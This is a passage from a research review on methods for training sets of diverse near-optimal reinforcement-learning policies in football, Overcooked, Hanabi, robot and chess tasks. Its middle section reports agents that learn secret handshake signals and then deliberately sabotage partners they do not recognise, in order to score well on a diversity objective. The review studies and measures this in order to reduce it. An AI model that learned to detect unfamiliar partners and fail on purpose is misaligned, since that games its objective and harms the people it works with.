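| SMERL | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

DvD matched SIPO in the first scenario and ran out of memory in the others. Repeated PPO, which has no diversity reward, found more routes than RSPO in two scenarios and more than SMERL in all three. SIPO's advantage over repeated PPO is small in the first scenario, but a set of four policies leaves little room for a larger advantage. With ten policies, SIPO-WD found 5.7 routes, compared with 3.7 for DIPG and 2.3 for RSPO.

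However, a new passing route isn't necessarily a good alternative. In the counter-attack runs that Fu and colleagues illustrate, the fourth policy won 17% of its games on average, while the first won 48%. The count uses winning episodes, so a policy that rarely scores can still add a route.

Experiments that replaced parts of SIPO support the case against comparing actions. With RSPO's cross-entropy as the diversity measure, the number of strategies found in the corner-kick scenario fell from 3.0 to 1.7. Adding the players' actions to SIPO-RBF's input reduced it from 2.7 to 1.0. In a scenario with only three attackers, adding actions made no difference, probably because every player was involved in the play. Fixing the multipliers also gave worse results, as did using RSPO's filter. However, Fu and colleagues kept the filter's other settings the same as SIPO's, so it may do better with different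 ones.

### Training one policy at a time or all together

Fu and colleagues proved that choosing policies one at a time loses no total reward if the novelty threshold is halved. They also argue that this is easier in practice, because training ten policies together involves 45 pairwise constraints at once, while training them one at a time never involves more than nine.

One test of this used a simple navigation task, where an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching any landmark. With four landmarks and four policies, policies trained one at a time reached 3.5 landmarks on average, compared with 2.0 for policies trained jointly. With five of each, the averages were 4.5 and 2.2. Joint training converged only when the agents explored very little, whereas a policy trained alone could tolerate more random exploration and train for longer.

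The advantage was much smaller in football. Joint training found 2.7 strategies in the smallest scenario, compared with 3.0 for SIPO, and ran out of memory in the other two. These results favour SIPO's one-at-a-time search when computing resources are limited. They are weaker evidence about which approach would do better with enough memory and a more stable joint algorithm. Training in sequence can also take longer overall.

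### Testing for a real alternative

One possible test is to remove the diversity reward, continue training on extrinsic reward alone, and see whether the behaviour persists. In the one-dimensional example with two peaks, a policy that the novelty threshold holds at position 1 returns to the first peak once the threshold is removed, whereas a policy at the second peak stays there even though it earns less reward.

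RSPO already does part of this by training on extrinsic reward alone once every episode passes its filter. The filter stays in place, so the policy still can't return to an earlier strategy. A further proposal is to remove the filter as well.

Surviving this test is neither necessary nor sufficient for policies to be meaningfully different. Attacking before moving may earn exactly as much as moving before attacking, so further training may leave both policies unchanged even though the difference is trivial. Training may also turn a useful backup into the usual policy through a series of small improvements. The test identifies local optima, which RSPO looks for, but a near-optimal policy doesn't have to be a local optimum.

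Another test is to change the environment and compare how the policies respond. Kumar and colleagues and Zahavy and colleagues both tried their sets on altered robots, mainly to see how well the sets still performed. Such experiments could also identify duplicates, though this use is again a proposal. The researcher would list changes to the environment and record which policies stay above a chosen return after each one. If a flood closes routes A and B but leaves C open, A and B are duplicates as protection against floods, even though their features differ. They would not be duplicates against a fallen tree that blocks only A. Whether two policies count as duplicates therefore depends on the list of changes, and each policy needs enough runs to distinguish a real failure from noise.

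Researchers have relied most on a third test, whether the policies look different to people. Zahavy and colleagues identified DOMiNO's ways of standing by watching them, and Zhou and colleagues consider watching replays the best way to distinguish policies in StarCraft. Fu and colleagues replaced part of this judgement with a fixed rule that others can repeat, by counting passing routes.

People's counts of strategies can also be uncertain. Zhou and colleagues list one strategy for repeated PPO in the table of diversity scores, but elsewhere they list two for the same battle, clearing the enemies from the left and from the right. These are mirror images, so either count is defensible. A stricter test would ask people to group shuffled recordings by strategy without knowing which policy produced each one.

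Some real differences are also invisible in a recording. The policies that Masood and Doshi-Velez trained for patients with low blood pressure differ in their doses of fluids and vasopressors, so a clinician has to compare the treatments to judge whether they are real alternatives.

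## Why does pressure to differ produce sabotage in cooperative games?

In a cooperative game, the reward can help show whether two policies differ in ways that matter. If players with different policies team up and still do well, their differences probably don't matter to the task. If they fail, their strategies may be incompatible. However, if training rewards an agent for failing with unfamiliar partners, the agent can also learn to fail on purpose.

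### Pairing players to measure difference

A policy for a two-player game specifies how each player acts. Its self-play return is the reward a team earns when both players follow it, and cross-play return is the reward when they follow different policies.

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, give an example from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. Two teams may divide the work the same way but walk different paths around the kitchen. Measures that compare actions count these teams as different, even though the teams could swap cooks without losing any reward.

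Most of this work aims at zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without practice. Agents trained only in self-play develop arbitrary habits and often fail with partners who don't share them. Training an agent with a varied set of partners should help.

An earlier method, from *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* by Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021), rewards a set of policies for producing different trajectories, while an extra policy learns to cooperate with all of them. In the card game Hanabi, which has a maximum score of 25, the diversity reward raised the extra policy's average cross-play score from 23.66 to 24.09. But Lupu and colleagues warn that policies can reach the maximum on this kind of measure even if they differ in only one action in a long sequence. Their method can compare shorter stretches of play to limit the problem.

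Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, use cross-play instead. Their method, LIPO, trains each policy to maximise

self-play return − λ × cross-play return

where the cross-play partner is whichever other policy in the set it works with best. They prove that incompatible policies cannot be similar. The converse is false, because two quite different strategies may work well together. LIPO therefore has an optional mutual-information reward that encourages variation within each policy.

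Cross-play can uncover strategies that action-based measures miss. In a test by Sarkar and colleagues, two players each made three moves, left or right, without seeing the other's moves, so neither could tell whether it was playing with its training partner. Random play reached one rewarded outcome a quarter of the time and a second one only once in 64 games. Two policies trained with an action-based diversity reward almost always both learned the common outcome. When training minimised cross-play return, the second policy consistently learned the rare one.

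### How a signal leads to sabotage

Now suppose that two cooks can see each other. An existing policy has both cooks walk clockwise and earns 10. We want a second policy, and there are three candidates:

| Second policy | Self-play return | Cross-play return | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk clockwise | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Walk anticlockwise | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Signal, then walk clockwise or sabotage | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 |

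The anticlockwise policy is a real alternative. It earns nothing in cross-play because the cooks keep colliding. The third policy cooks exactly as the existing one does, apart from a signal at the start. It can develop as follows:

1. One cook puts a plate in an odd place, and its usual partner picks the plate up. This wastes a little time and costs 0.5.
2. A cook from the existing policy ignores the plate, which reveals that it is a stranger.
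3. Training rewards a low return with strangers, so the first cook learns to block the stove whenever the plate stays where it is.
4. The usual partner always picks up the plate, so blocking the stove never lowers the self-play return.

With an optimality ratio of 0.9, all three candidates meet the reward floor of 9. The saboteur scores higher than a plain copy for any λ above 0.05. It scores higher than the anticlockwise policy for every λ, because signalling loses less reward than walking the other way. The saboteur and the anticlockwise policy both earn 0 in cross-play, so cross-play returns alone cannot distinguish them.

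Sarkar and colleagues call such signals handshakes. Charakorn and colleagues acknowledge that LIPO gives agents an incentive to act against partners who behave differently, and that these agents might refuse to adapt to a person. They suggest that an adaptive agent trained with these partners could still learn to go along with whatever its partner does.

### Counting sabotage in Hanabi

*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens. In Hanabi, players see their partner's cards but not their own, and must use a limited number of hints to play cards in the right order. The team loses one of its three lives for each wrong card, and scores 0 if it loses all three.

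Cui and colleagues trained new policies to be incompatible with each of four existing ones:

- Rank Bot, which favours hints about a card's number
- Color Bot, which favours hints about its colour
- Clone Bot, which imitates human players
- OBL, from a training method that discourages arbitrary conventions

"Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi" compares its method, ADVERSITY, with a simpler version of LIPO. This baseline spent three quarters of its training in self-play and a quarter with the existing policy, where the sign of its reward was reversed. A play counted as sabotage if earlier hints had shown that the card was unplayable.

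| Existing policy | Cross-play score, baseline | Cross-play score, ADVERSITY | Sabotages per game, baseline | Sabotages per game, ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 0.00 | 1.94 | 2.36 | 0.06 |
| Color Bot | 0.01 | 2.98 | 1.14 | 0.10 |
| Clone Bot | 0.00 | 7.48 | 2.17 | 0.05 |
| OBL | 0.00 | 9.07 | 2.04 | 0.09 |

Both methods scored about 24 in self-play, so a reward floor would not have separated them. The baseline got its low cross-play scores by sabotaging games, although those scores alone make it look more diverse in every row. It caused 2.67 of the three possible life losses per game, compared with 1.42 for ADVERSITY. The count for Color Bot is probably too low, because there the baseline mostly played cards it had no hints about, which is poor play but falls outside the strict definition of sabotage.

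Pairing the policies with other partners provides a second check for sabotage. One baseline policy trained against Rank Bot had learned to fail with everyone except itself, scoring about 1 with Color Bot and 0.5 with OBL. The corresponding ADVERSITY policy scored about 20 with each, having learned a style that suited some partners and not others.

### Hiding who the partner is

ADVERSITY prevents the new policy from recognizing its partner by choosing the partner at random again at every turn. During training, it simulates the next few moves. With some probability, the simulated partner is the existing policy and the reward is reversed; otherwise, the partner is the new policy itself. ADVERSITY also redraws the hidden cards as if the simulated partner's policy, or an earlier version of it, had played the whole game so far. The new policy therefore can't use past signals to tell which policy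 will move next.

The sabotage rate fell to 0.05–0.10 plays per game. OBL makes 0.057 such plays per game with its own partner, so the remaining rate is about what mistakes and risky bets normally produce. But the method needs a lot of computation and applies only to games where players take turns and see each other's actions. It also relies on hidden information that it can reinterpret, which Overcooked doesn't have.

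Sarkar and colleagues designed CoMeDi for games where everything is visible. It trains policies one at a time and adds a third kind of episode, called mixed-play. Until a random moment in the episode, each player's moves come at random from either the new policy or an earlier one. The new policy then controls all the players, and CoMeDi trains it to maximise the reward from that moment on. In the kitchen example, the agent would sometimes find the plate untouched and still have to cook with its usual partner, so blocking the stove would now reduce its reward.

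The test was a game with two players on a line of five positions. Each player moves one or two positions at a time, and the team scores when both land on the same position. A perfect game earns 2.0. Stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty, so it is an easy form of sabotage to count.

| Weight on mixed-play | Self-play return | Cross-play return | Cross-play games where a player steps off | Perfect cross-play games |
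|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% |

Without mixed-play, the second policy earned only 81% of the best return, so an optimality ratio of 0.9 would have rejected it. A reward floor can therefore exclude sabotage when signalling lowers the return enough, but the Hanabi saboteurs signalled with almost no loss of return. Too much mixed-play can make the new policy too similar to the first. At a weight of 1, the new policy matched the first one's moves in about a quarter of games.

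Sarkar and colleagues then trained Overcooked agents on sets of eight policies and paired them with 25 people. The agent whose training partners were trained with mixed-play scored 3.68 on average, compared with 2.48 for the agent whose partners were trained without it. Expert human partners averaged 3.25. Removing sabotage from the training partners probably helped, but the first agent was also better at the game in general, serving 5.36 dishes per game in self-play compared with the other agent's 3.06.

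### Sabotage without a signal

Hiding the partner's identity can't prevent every kind of sabotage. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a game in which each player chooses once and sees nothing beforehand. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and both receive the number where the row and column meet.

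| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The two sensible policies are A with C and B with E. Each earns 1 in self-play, and both mixed teams earn 0. Replacing C with D in the first policy lowers its self-play return to 0.9, which still meets the floor at α = 0.9. The mixed team of B and D earns −1, so the average cross-play return drops from 0 to −0.5. If a policy's score is its self-play return minus λ times this average, the change raises the score for any λ above 0.2. But D earns less than C whatever the other player does, so it raises the score only by lowering the return of mixed teams.

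Lauffer and colleagues therefore require every policy to be rational, meaning it is the best response to at least one possible partner. D fails this test. Their method, Rational Policy Gradient (RPG), gives each agent a training partner called a manipulator. Training rewards the agent almost entirely for earning a high return with its manipulator, and never for a low return with anyone. The manipulator predicts how the agent will learn from its play, and uses this to steer the agent towards a strategy that does well in self-play and badly in cross-play.

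They compared RPG with CoMeDi and with plain cross-play minimisation in Cramped Room, a small Overcooked kitchen:

| Method | Self-play return | Cross-play return |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-play minimisation | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| RPG | 240 | 240 |

Agents from the first two methods stood in front of the plate dispenser so that an unfamiliar partner couldn't finish a dish. Mixed-play had stopped players from stepping off the line, but it did not stop this blocking.

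In another game, players earned a reward for collecting coins of the same colour, and both lost 0.1 for every step that either spent in one corner. CoMeDi's agents learned to incur this penalty when playing with unfamiliar partners, while RPG's agents avoided the corner. In the original game, which had no penalty, RPG's agents learned to prefer different colours, but when two of them played together, they adapted and collected matching coins.

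Lauffer and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that Cramped Room contains very little real diversity. RPG also gives each agent some practice with the others in the set, at a weight of 0.1 in Overcooked, which directly rewards success in cross-play. In a separate test in the same kitchen, RPG found a rational partner that walked anticlockwise, and a fixed policy that relied on clockwise movement earned 4.6 with it instead of 240. So incompatible strategies exist there, at least for agents that can't adapt to each other.

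The rationality rule also doesn't exclude all sabotage. If a partner blocks the kitchen completely, every policy earns 0 with that partner, so even sabotage counts as a best response, although training with such a partner gives the agent no reason to learn it. The rule can't simply replace a reward floor in single-agent tasks either. With no partner to respond to, only optimal policies are rational, so the delivery robot would have to reject route B for earning 9.5 instead of 10.

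Researchers have reduced sabotage, sometimes to the level of ordinary mistakes, but no known method removes it in general. There is no proof that RPG converges to rational policies, and it takes about three times as long as plain cross-play minimisation. Lauffer and colleagues describe two other methods from 2025 in which sabotage arose while training difficult partners. One mixes states from self-play and cross-play, much as CoMeDi does, and the other limits the partner to behaviour that a generative model can produce.

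### Failing with strangers by accident

A low cross-play return can also come from inexperience. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that a partner with slightly different timing or movements can put an agent in states it has never seen, where it fails entirely. Exposing agents to more of these states during training nearly closed the gap between self-play and cross-play in the original Overcooked kitchens. Two policies with a large gap may therefore have compatible strategies but have seen too few states in training.

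These causes need different checks. If inexperience is the problem, extra training on unfamiliar states should raise the cross-play return. To detect sabotage, researchers can count moves that no sensible player would make, as Cui and colleagues did, but they have to define those moves for each game. For example, standing in front of a plate dispenser is harmless when a cook is collecting a plate, so whether it counts would depend on how long the cook stays there.

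## Why do these searches miss alternatives that exist?

A search with a sound measure of difference can still return near-copies because training never explores the alternatives that the measure would reward. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, a 2025 paper on robot skill discovery, distinguishes the reachable skill space, everything a robot could do, from the achieved skill space, what its policy has mastered. The same distinction applies to near-optimal policies. For example, if a walker could stand in ten ways and the search found three, a better diversity measure would not by itself find the other seven.

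### Getting past a post

Suppose a robot arm pushes a puck towards a goal, and a post stands halfway. The puck's sideways position as it passes the post is x. If x is between −1 and 1, the puck hits the post and the arm earns 0. Otherwise it earns 10 − 2(|x| − 1), so a wider detour earns less. With α = 0.9 the floor is 9, so the puck can pass at a distance of 1 to 1.5 on either side.

Suppose DOMiNO's first policy settles at x = 1 and a second policy starts close by at 1.1. The diversity reward pushes the second policy away from the first, further right, until it reaches the floor at 1.5. The search misses the left-hand route at −1.5, which earns the same 9 and is five times as far from the first policy, because the diversity reward pushes in the opposite direction.

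Lowering the return floor doesn't help. At α = 0.5, the second policy moves out to 3.5, which is 2.5 from the first policy, the same distance as the left-hand route at −1.5. The diversity score is therefore the same as if the search had found the left-hand route, but the second policy loses half the return and still passes on the right.

The search can discover the left-hand route only if some run goes there by accident. Suppose the puck takes 50 steps to reach the post, and exploration adds an independent sideways nudge with a standard deviation of 0.05 at each step. The nudges mostly cancel, so the total drift has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √50 ≈ 0.35. Drifting from 1 to −1 would take about 5.7 standard deviations, which happens about once in 130 million runs. It is even rarer if the policy corrects its course. Until such a run occurs, the diversity reward cannot reinforce the left-hand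 route.

Smaller drifts to the left hit the post, which lowers the second policy's average return. The Lagrange multiplier for its reward floor then rises, and the extrinsic reward pushes the policy back to the right. SMERL gives those failed runs no diversity reward. RSPO removes the push by withholding extrinsic reward from runs that resemble an earlier policy. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* similarly masks the reward where earlier behaviours went, and it keeps the mask fixed while each new agent trains. The agent then gains nothing by returning to the known side, but it still has to reach the other side.

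### A path that stays above the floor

The post seems to split the near-optimal policies into two separate groups. For policies that can act at random, it doesn't. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023), in *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a continuous path connects any two policies above a given return without dropping below it. Their proof mixes the two occupancy measures:

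d = (1 − t) · d₁ + t · d₂

Return is a weighted sum over the occupancy measure, so the mixture earns (1 − t) · R₁ + t · R₂, which is never less than the lower of the two returns. In the example, the arm goes left on a fraction t of its runs and right on the rest. As t rises from 0 to 1, the mixture shifts from the right-hand route to the left-hand one, and the arm never hits the post.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and that every policy keeps visiting every state. Zeng and colleagues extend it to a class of large neural networks that choose from a finite list of actions. In these settings, therefore, the floor alone doesn't make the alternatives unreachable. But constructing the path requires both policies, so a search that has found only one can't use this construction to find the other.

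Many robot policies can't follow such a path anyway. For continuous movements, researchers often use a Gaussian policy, which picks actions from a bell curve around one preferred action. To change sides, the centre of the curve has to move through actions that hit the post. *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) illustrates this problem using an agent that starts in the middle of several symmetrically placed goals. A Gaussian policy averages the opposite directions and barely moves. A diffusion policy, which starts with a random action and gradually removes the noise, can favour several directions at once and reaches different goals.

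A latent-conditioned policy avoids the averaging because it can prefer a different action for each z, but training still has to find a route for each z separately.

### Searching over whole trajectories first

Braun and colleagues studied this failure in *Trajectory First*, which they posted in June 2025 and published in the Reinforcement Learning Journal in 2026. Their four tasks were a maze, pushing a cube, pressing buttons and flipping a cube. DOMiNO explored too little and found only a limited variety of behaviour. Their remedy splits training into two stages:

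1. The first stage searches over whole trajectories, looking for different ones that earn high reward. Each trajectory is a spline, a smooth curve that a few control points determine.
2. The second stage distils these trajectories into policies that choose every action from the current state, so that they can react when something goes wrong.

The first stage helps in the puck example because moving one control point shifts many steps in the same direction. If the arm draws one sideways nudge with a standard deviation of 0.05 and repeats it for all 50 steps, the total drift has a standard deviation of 2.5. About 21% of runs then pass the post on the left, compared with one in 130 million before, although the nudge at each step is no larger.

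The curriculum increased diversity by a factor of about 1.5 while keeping task performance high. That factor alone doesn't show whether the policies found new routes. In the puck example, moving the second policy from 1.5 to 1.75 would also increase its distance from the first by half, but it would stay on the same side. The paper plots its results for each task, and a reader has to look at the behaviours to tell whether the policies took new routes.

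### The running maximum

Braun and colleagues set the floor from the highest return any policy has reached so far, whereas DOMiNO sets it from its first policy's current return. Suppose that first policy earns 6, then 10, then temporarily drops to 7. At α = 0.9, DOMiNO's floor rises from 5.4 to 9 and then falls to 6.3, while Braun and colleagues' floor stays at 9. Their floor also rises for all the other policies when a later policy finds a better solution.

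The drawback is that one lucky estimate raises the maximum permanently. Suppose the true best return is 10 and each estimate of it has a standard deviation of 0.2. After 1,000 independent estimates, the highest will typically be about 10.65, which puts the floor at 9.58 instead of 9. Route B in the delivery example, with a return of 9.5, would no longer qualify. Averaging over more runs before updating the maximum would reduce this error.

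Braun and colleagues used the running maximum in every method they compared, so it can't explain the advantage of searching over trajectories. It is less clear whether the running maximum itself affects diversity, because the paper's text and one of its captions contradict each other on this.

### What the trajectory stage assumes

A spline helps when the alternatives differ in the overall shape of a movement. Evolutionary searches for robot manipulation have relied on similar assumptions. According to *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026), early work searched over parametrised curves, and later work produced very large collections of movements by building in knowledge of the task. *QDTraj* (2026) searches for ways to move articulated objects, such as doors, and found some that a human demonstrator would probably not have thought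 of. But finding many ways to grasp an object did not guarantee finding many ways to move it, which also depended on how the method generated trajectories.

Smooth paths may be a poor way to describe behaviour in tasks where contact matters most, because a hand can trace many new curves through the air without touching anything. In *ContactExplorer*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) argue that rewarding new states works well for navigation and walking but not for dexterous manipulation. Their method counts which parts of the hand have touched which regions of the object, with separate counts for different states of the object. It rewards new contacts and guides the hand towards regions it has rarely touched. They designed it to solve difficult tasks, not to collect a set of solutions, but its contact counts could give a diversity search a more useful space to explore.

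Searching over trajectories also takes many complete runs, and some will fail badly. With the repeated nudge, about 29% of runs in the puck example hit the post. Such collisions matter little in a simulator but could damage a physical robot.

Trajectory search can also miss alternatives when its features are poorly chosen. If the features record only the puck's final position, they don't distinguish between the two routes to it, so the search may keep only one.

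Finally, the second stage has to preserve the routes found in the first. A single Gaussian policy that imitates both routes, without an input indicating which one to follow, may average them and hit the post. Giving the policy a different z for each trajectory would prevent this. The policy must also learn what to do when the puck slips, which a fixed curve does not specify.

### Rare alternatives in pretrained policies

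A policy trained on human demonstrations may already contain alternatives that it rarely uses. If each run has a 1% chance of taking another route, the chance of seeing that route at least once is 15% in 16 runs and 92% in 256 runs.

Li and colleagues examined this in two robot controllers before adding their bonus for succeeding in varied ways. As ordinary reinforcement learning raised one controller's success rate from 41% to 75%, its runs became more alike overall, but its successful runs became less alike. The researchers then sampled up to 256 runs from each of 32 starting arrangements. Before reinforcement learning, the controller needed many more attempts to succeed, but with enough attempts it nearly matched the trained version. The trained version also covered more of the known solutions in a small number of runs.

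However, the known solutions were those the original controller had produced in its 256 runs, so a new solution would not have counted. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning made existing alternatives easier to sample, but it cannot show whether reinforcement learning discovered others.

Training can also eliminate alternatives that a policy already has. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) starts with a policy that reaches four targets, then improves it while limiting how far it may differ from the original. With a tight limit, the policy still reached several targets. With a looser limit of 0.1, it reached only one, even though all four earned the same reward.

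In *Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion Policies*, Yu, Sanokowski and Khadiv (2026) deliberately search for rare behaviours. Their method steers a diffusion policy towards actions that are unusual for it, but not so unusual that a trajectory optimiser can't correct the resulting movements. The optimiser then corrects them, and the method adds the successful ones to the training data for the next version of the policy.

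An action sequence counted as usefully rare if it fell between the 90th and 98.5th percentiles of rarity. The sampler produced such sequences 59% of the time, compared with 5% for ordinary sampling, and none of its samples were rarer than the upper limit. In a simple test where the demonstrations only turned right but turning left earned the same reward, the full method recovered the left turn. In simulated manipulation tasks, it found different grasps and different orders of subtasks, and three of the discoveries also worked when replayed on a real robot. As in *Trajectory First*, optimising whole movements finds behaviour that small adjustments to a policy would probably miss.

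### Diversity from recorded data

An offline method learns from recorded behaviour and never runs the robot during training. Vlastelica, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Diversity Maximization Under Imitation Constraints*, maximise the mutual information between skills and states while keeping each skill's state occupancy close to an expert's. This replaces the reward floor with an imitation constraint:

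KL divergence from the expert's state occupancy ≤ ε

Here ε limits the divergence, not the loss of return. *Dual-Force* keeps this type of constraint but replaces the mutual-information objective with DOMiNO's Van der Waals objective. This removes the discriminator, which is hard to train on recorded data while the rewards keep changing.

To estimate a new policy's expected features without running it, *Dual-Force* weights each recorded step by the new policy's occupancy of that state and action divided by their frequency in the data. Suppose a log contains 80 deliveries on route A, 15 on B and 5 on C. To evaluate a policy that always takes C, the method weights the C trips by 20 and the others by 0, so the estimate depends on only five trips. If a route was never recorded, there are no trips to weight, so the method cannot evaluate it even if it is a good route.

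The experiments used a simulated four-legged robot. In the walking task, the expert kept its body at a medium height, while the other recordings also included low and high walking. *Dual-Force* recovered all three heights as clearly separate groups. In the second task, the method learned to reach a target behind a box by climbing over the box or going around it. Most of this variety was already in the recordings, which came from an earlier online search for diverse policies. The results show that offline training can separate the alternatives in a mixed dataset, but an earlier search has to find them first.

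The imitation constraint was also fairly loose. The walking task used ε = 4, which could allow a skill to spend all its time in states where the expert spends only e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, of its time. The final evaluation kept only skills that earned at least half the expert's return, an optimality ratio of 0.5, so these skills may not be near-optimal under DOMiNO's stricter settings.

A policy can also miss alternatives that its demonstrations show equally often. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports tests of ordinary diffusion policies on seven tasks with balanced demonstrations. In one task, pushing a T-shaped block, 97.6% of runs used the same one of two solutions. In a task with four ways to place a shoe, one way never appeared. In two tasks that a real humanoid robot could do with either arm, the policy always used the same arm. The favoured solution could vary between training runs, so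 training again with a different random seed might recover a missing one.

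## Do diverse near-optimal sets prove useful?

The main reason to build a diverse set is that at least one of its policies may still work when conditions change. The experiments on SMERL and DOMiNO tested this by changing a simulated robot or its surroundings after training. The agent tried each policy in the changed environment and kept the best one, without further training. Picking the best of several policies can help even when they are nearly identical, so the results depend heavily on what the researchers compared each set with.

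### SMERL with obstacles, forces and failed motors

Kumar and colleagues trained five policies on each of three tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. One was HalfCheetah-Goal, and the other two rewarded a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper for moving at up to a target speed. They then put an obstacle in the robot's path, pushed one of its joints for a few time steps, or disabled some of its motors for up to 100 steps. They increased each change in stages and averaged the results over three training runs.

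SMERL consistently did as well as or better than SAC, the standard algorithm it builds on, whether SAC had one policy or five. Its lead over five SAC policies is better evidence that diversity helps, because having several policies to try helped even without a diversity reward. Five SAC policies beat one in every test except HalfCheetah-Goal with an obstacle. When the changes were large, every method failed most of the tasks.

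SMERL withholds the diversity reward from poor policies. Always adding the diversity reward to the extrinsic reward worked better than SMERL when the walker's motors failed and somewhat better when the walker met an obstacle, but it was comparable or worse in the other tests. Withholding the reward from poor policies therefore seems to make the benefit of diversity more consistent, but it isn't always necessary.

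The clearest sign that the policies can replace one another comes from tests that push the half-cheetah. Policy 5 had the best return (the closest to zero) in the original environment, but other policies did better under stronger pushes.

| Force | Best policy | Its return | Return of policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −72.3 | −72.3 |
| 100 | 5 | −83.8 | −83.8 |
| 300 | 1 | −222.7 | −424.1 |
| 500 | 3 | −283.7 | −669.5 |
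| 700 | 3 | −769.7 | −913.9 |
| 900 | 2 | −1238.3 | −1282.5 |

At forces of 300 and 500, changing policy cut the loss roughly in half. At 900 it made little difference, since all five policies did only slightly better than a robot that stands still, which would score −1500. These figures come from a single, noisy training run.

The result was different with obstacles. In the same training run, policy 5 was the best at every obstacle height, and its return never fell below −74.3. The other four policies did not help there, so any advantage over SAC in that run came from policy 5. A set can score well in a changed environment because it contains one robust policy, even if its other policies do not help.

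### DOMiNO on altered walkers

Zahavy and colleagues ran a larger test, with ten policies per set and 20 training runs. They used the two-legged walker's standing and walking tasks and changed the environment in five ways. Four changes altered the robot's body or the simulation's physics, and the fifth repeatedly disabled two joints. They tried each policy for ten episodes in the changed environment. They then ran the best policy for 40 more episodes and divided its average reward by that of a single policy trained on extrinsic reward alone.

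DOMiNO matched the single policy under small changes and earned about 1.5 to 2 times as much reward under large ones. This ratio can make a modest gain look large, because the single policy may earn very little under large changes. For example, a rise from 100 to 200 is a factor of 2 even if the original task gave a reward of 1,000. Every method's absolute reward fell as the changes grew, but DOMiNO's fell more slowly.

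The agent probably needs fewer trials than the main experiment used, because DOMiNO still beat the single policy with about 30 episodes in total, or three per policy.

The researchers also trained BipedalWalker agents on flat ground only, then changed the size of the robot's legs or added stumps, pits or stairs. Diversity helped with altered legs, stumps and pits but made little difference on stairs. Even with diversity, performance on rough ground dropped sharply.

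### Several tries or different policies?

Part of the apparent gain from trying several policies can be luck. Suppose the delivery robot has five copies of route A, and each trip returns 10 on average with a standard deviation of 2. If it tries every copy once, the best of the five trips will return about 12.3 on average, but the next trip with the chosen copy will still average 10. The SMERL and DOMiNO tests avoid counting this luck as a gain by running the chosen policy again and scoring only the new episodes.

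A second possibility is that any five or ten policies would differ enough by chance. To check this, Zahavy and colleagues trained ten policies with no diversity reward. The ten did about as well as a single policy, and they concluded that training had found the same policy ten times. Extra tries alone therefore gained almost nothing in DOMiNO's test, but they explained part of the gain in SMERL's.

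Both controls are limited because all the ordinary policies shared one latent-conditioned network. Without a diversity reward, nothing trains the network to behave differently for different values of z. Separate training runs can vary much more. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports substantially different behaviour from runs that differed only in random seed. In a peg-insertion task, some policies learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it. This worked in simulation but tended to fail on the physical robot because it needs precise timing.

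The researchers dealt with this by training several ordinary policies, adding random noise to their actions in simulation, and keeping the one that succeeded most often. Success under noise correlated well with success on the real robot. This method is a serious alternative to a diversity search, since it needs neither a diversity reward nor trials in the new environment. However, ten runs take about ten times as much training as one, while SMERL and DOMiNO train all their policies in a single network.

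### A team of chess players

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of control in chess. They started from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and used DOMiNO's Van der Waals reward to train one latent-conditioned network to act as ten players. The features recorded where each player's pieces tended to stand and whether the player could still castle. The researchers gave the extrinsic reward a fixed weight instead of setting a reward floor, so there was no guarantee that each player would be nearly as strong as the best. As in DOMiNO, one player received no diversity reward.

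The players had visibly different styles. Some castled earlier than others, for example, and one preferred to develop a bishop along the long diagonal. In matches against ordinary AlphaZero from 74 opening positions, the team gained in two ways:

| Who plays for the team | Score against AlphaZero | Elo advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The player with no diversity reward | 54.25% | 29.6 |
| The player chosen for each opening | 57.18% | 50.3 |
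| The best player in hindsight | 58.6% | 60.3 |

More than half of the 50-point advantage in Elo, the usual rating scale for chess players, came from the one player that had never received a diversity reward. It may have improved by training against more varied opponents. Choosing a player for each opening added another 21 points, because different players were strong in different openings. Zahavy and colleagues chose using the players' results from up to 499 other rounds in the same opening. A team could use this method to prepare for known openings, but not for a position it had never seen.

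For puzzles, the team had to choose without such a record. Each player searched for a move, and a rule then picked one player based on the players' own estimates of how good their positions were. On one set of hard puzzles, the team solved 9.16% more than its player with no diversity reward. On the other four sets, the results ranged from 0.61% fewer to 1.67% more. The team would have solved more puzzles if it had always picked a player with the right answer, so the usefulness of a diverse set depends on the method for choosing from it.

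To separate the effect of diversity from the effect of extra attempts, the researchers let the player with no diversity reward search the same puzzle repeatedly. A team of diverse players solved more puzzles than this one player in the same number of attempts, at every team size and search length they tested, which is good evidence that diversity itself helped.

They also treated three separate AlphaZero training runs as a team. This team did much better than one run, so ordinary random variation also produced useful differences. A team built from three runs of the diverse version did better still. The paper doesn't make clear whether that team had three players or all 15 from its three networks, so extra tries may explain some of its lead.

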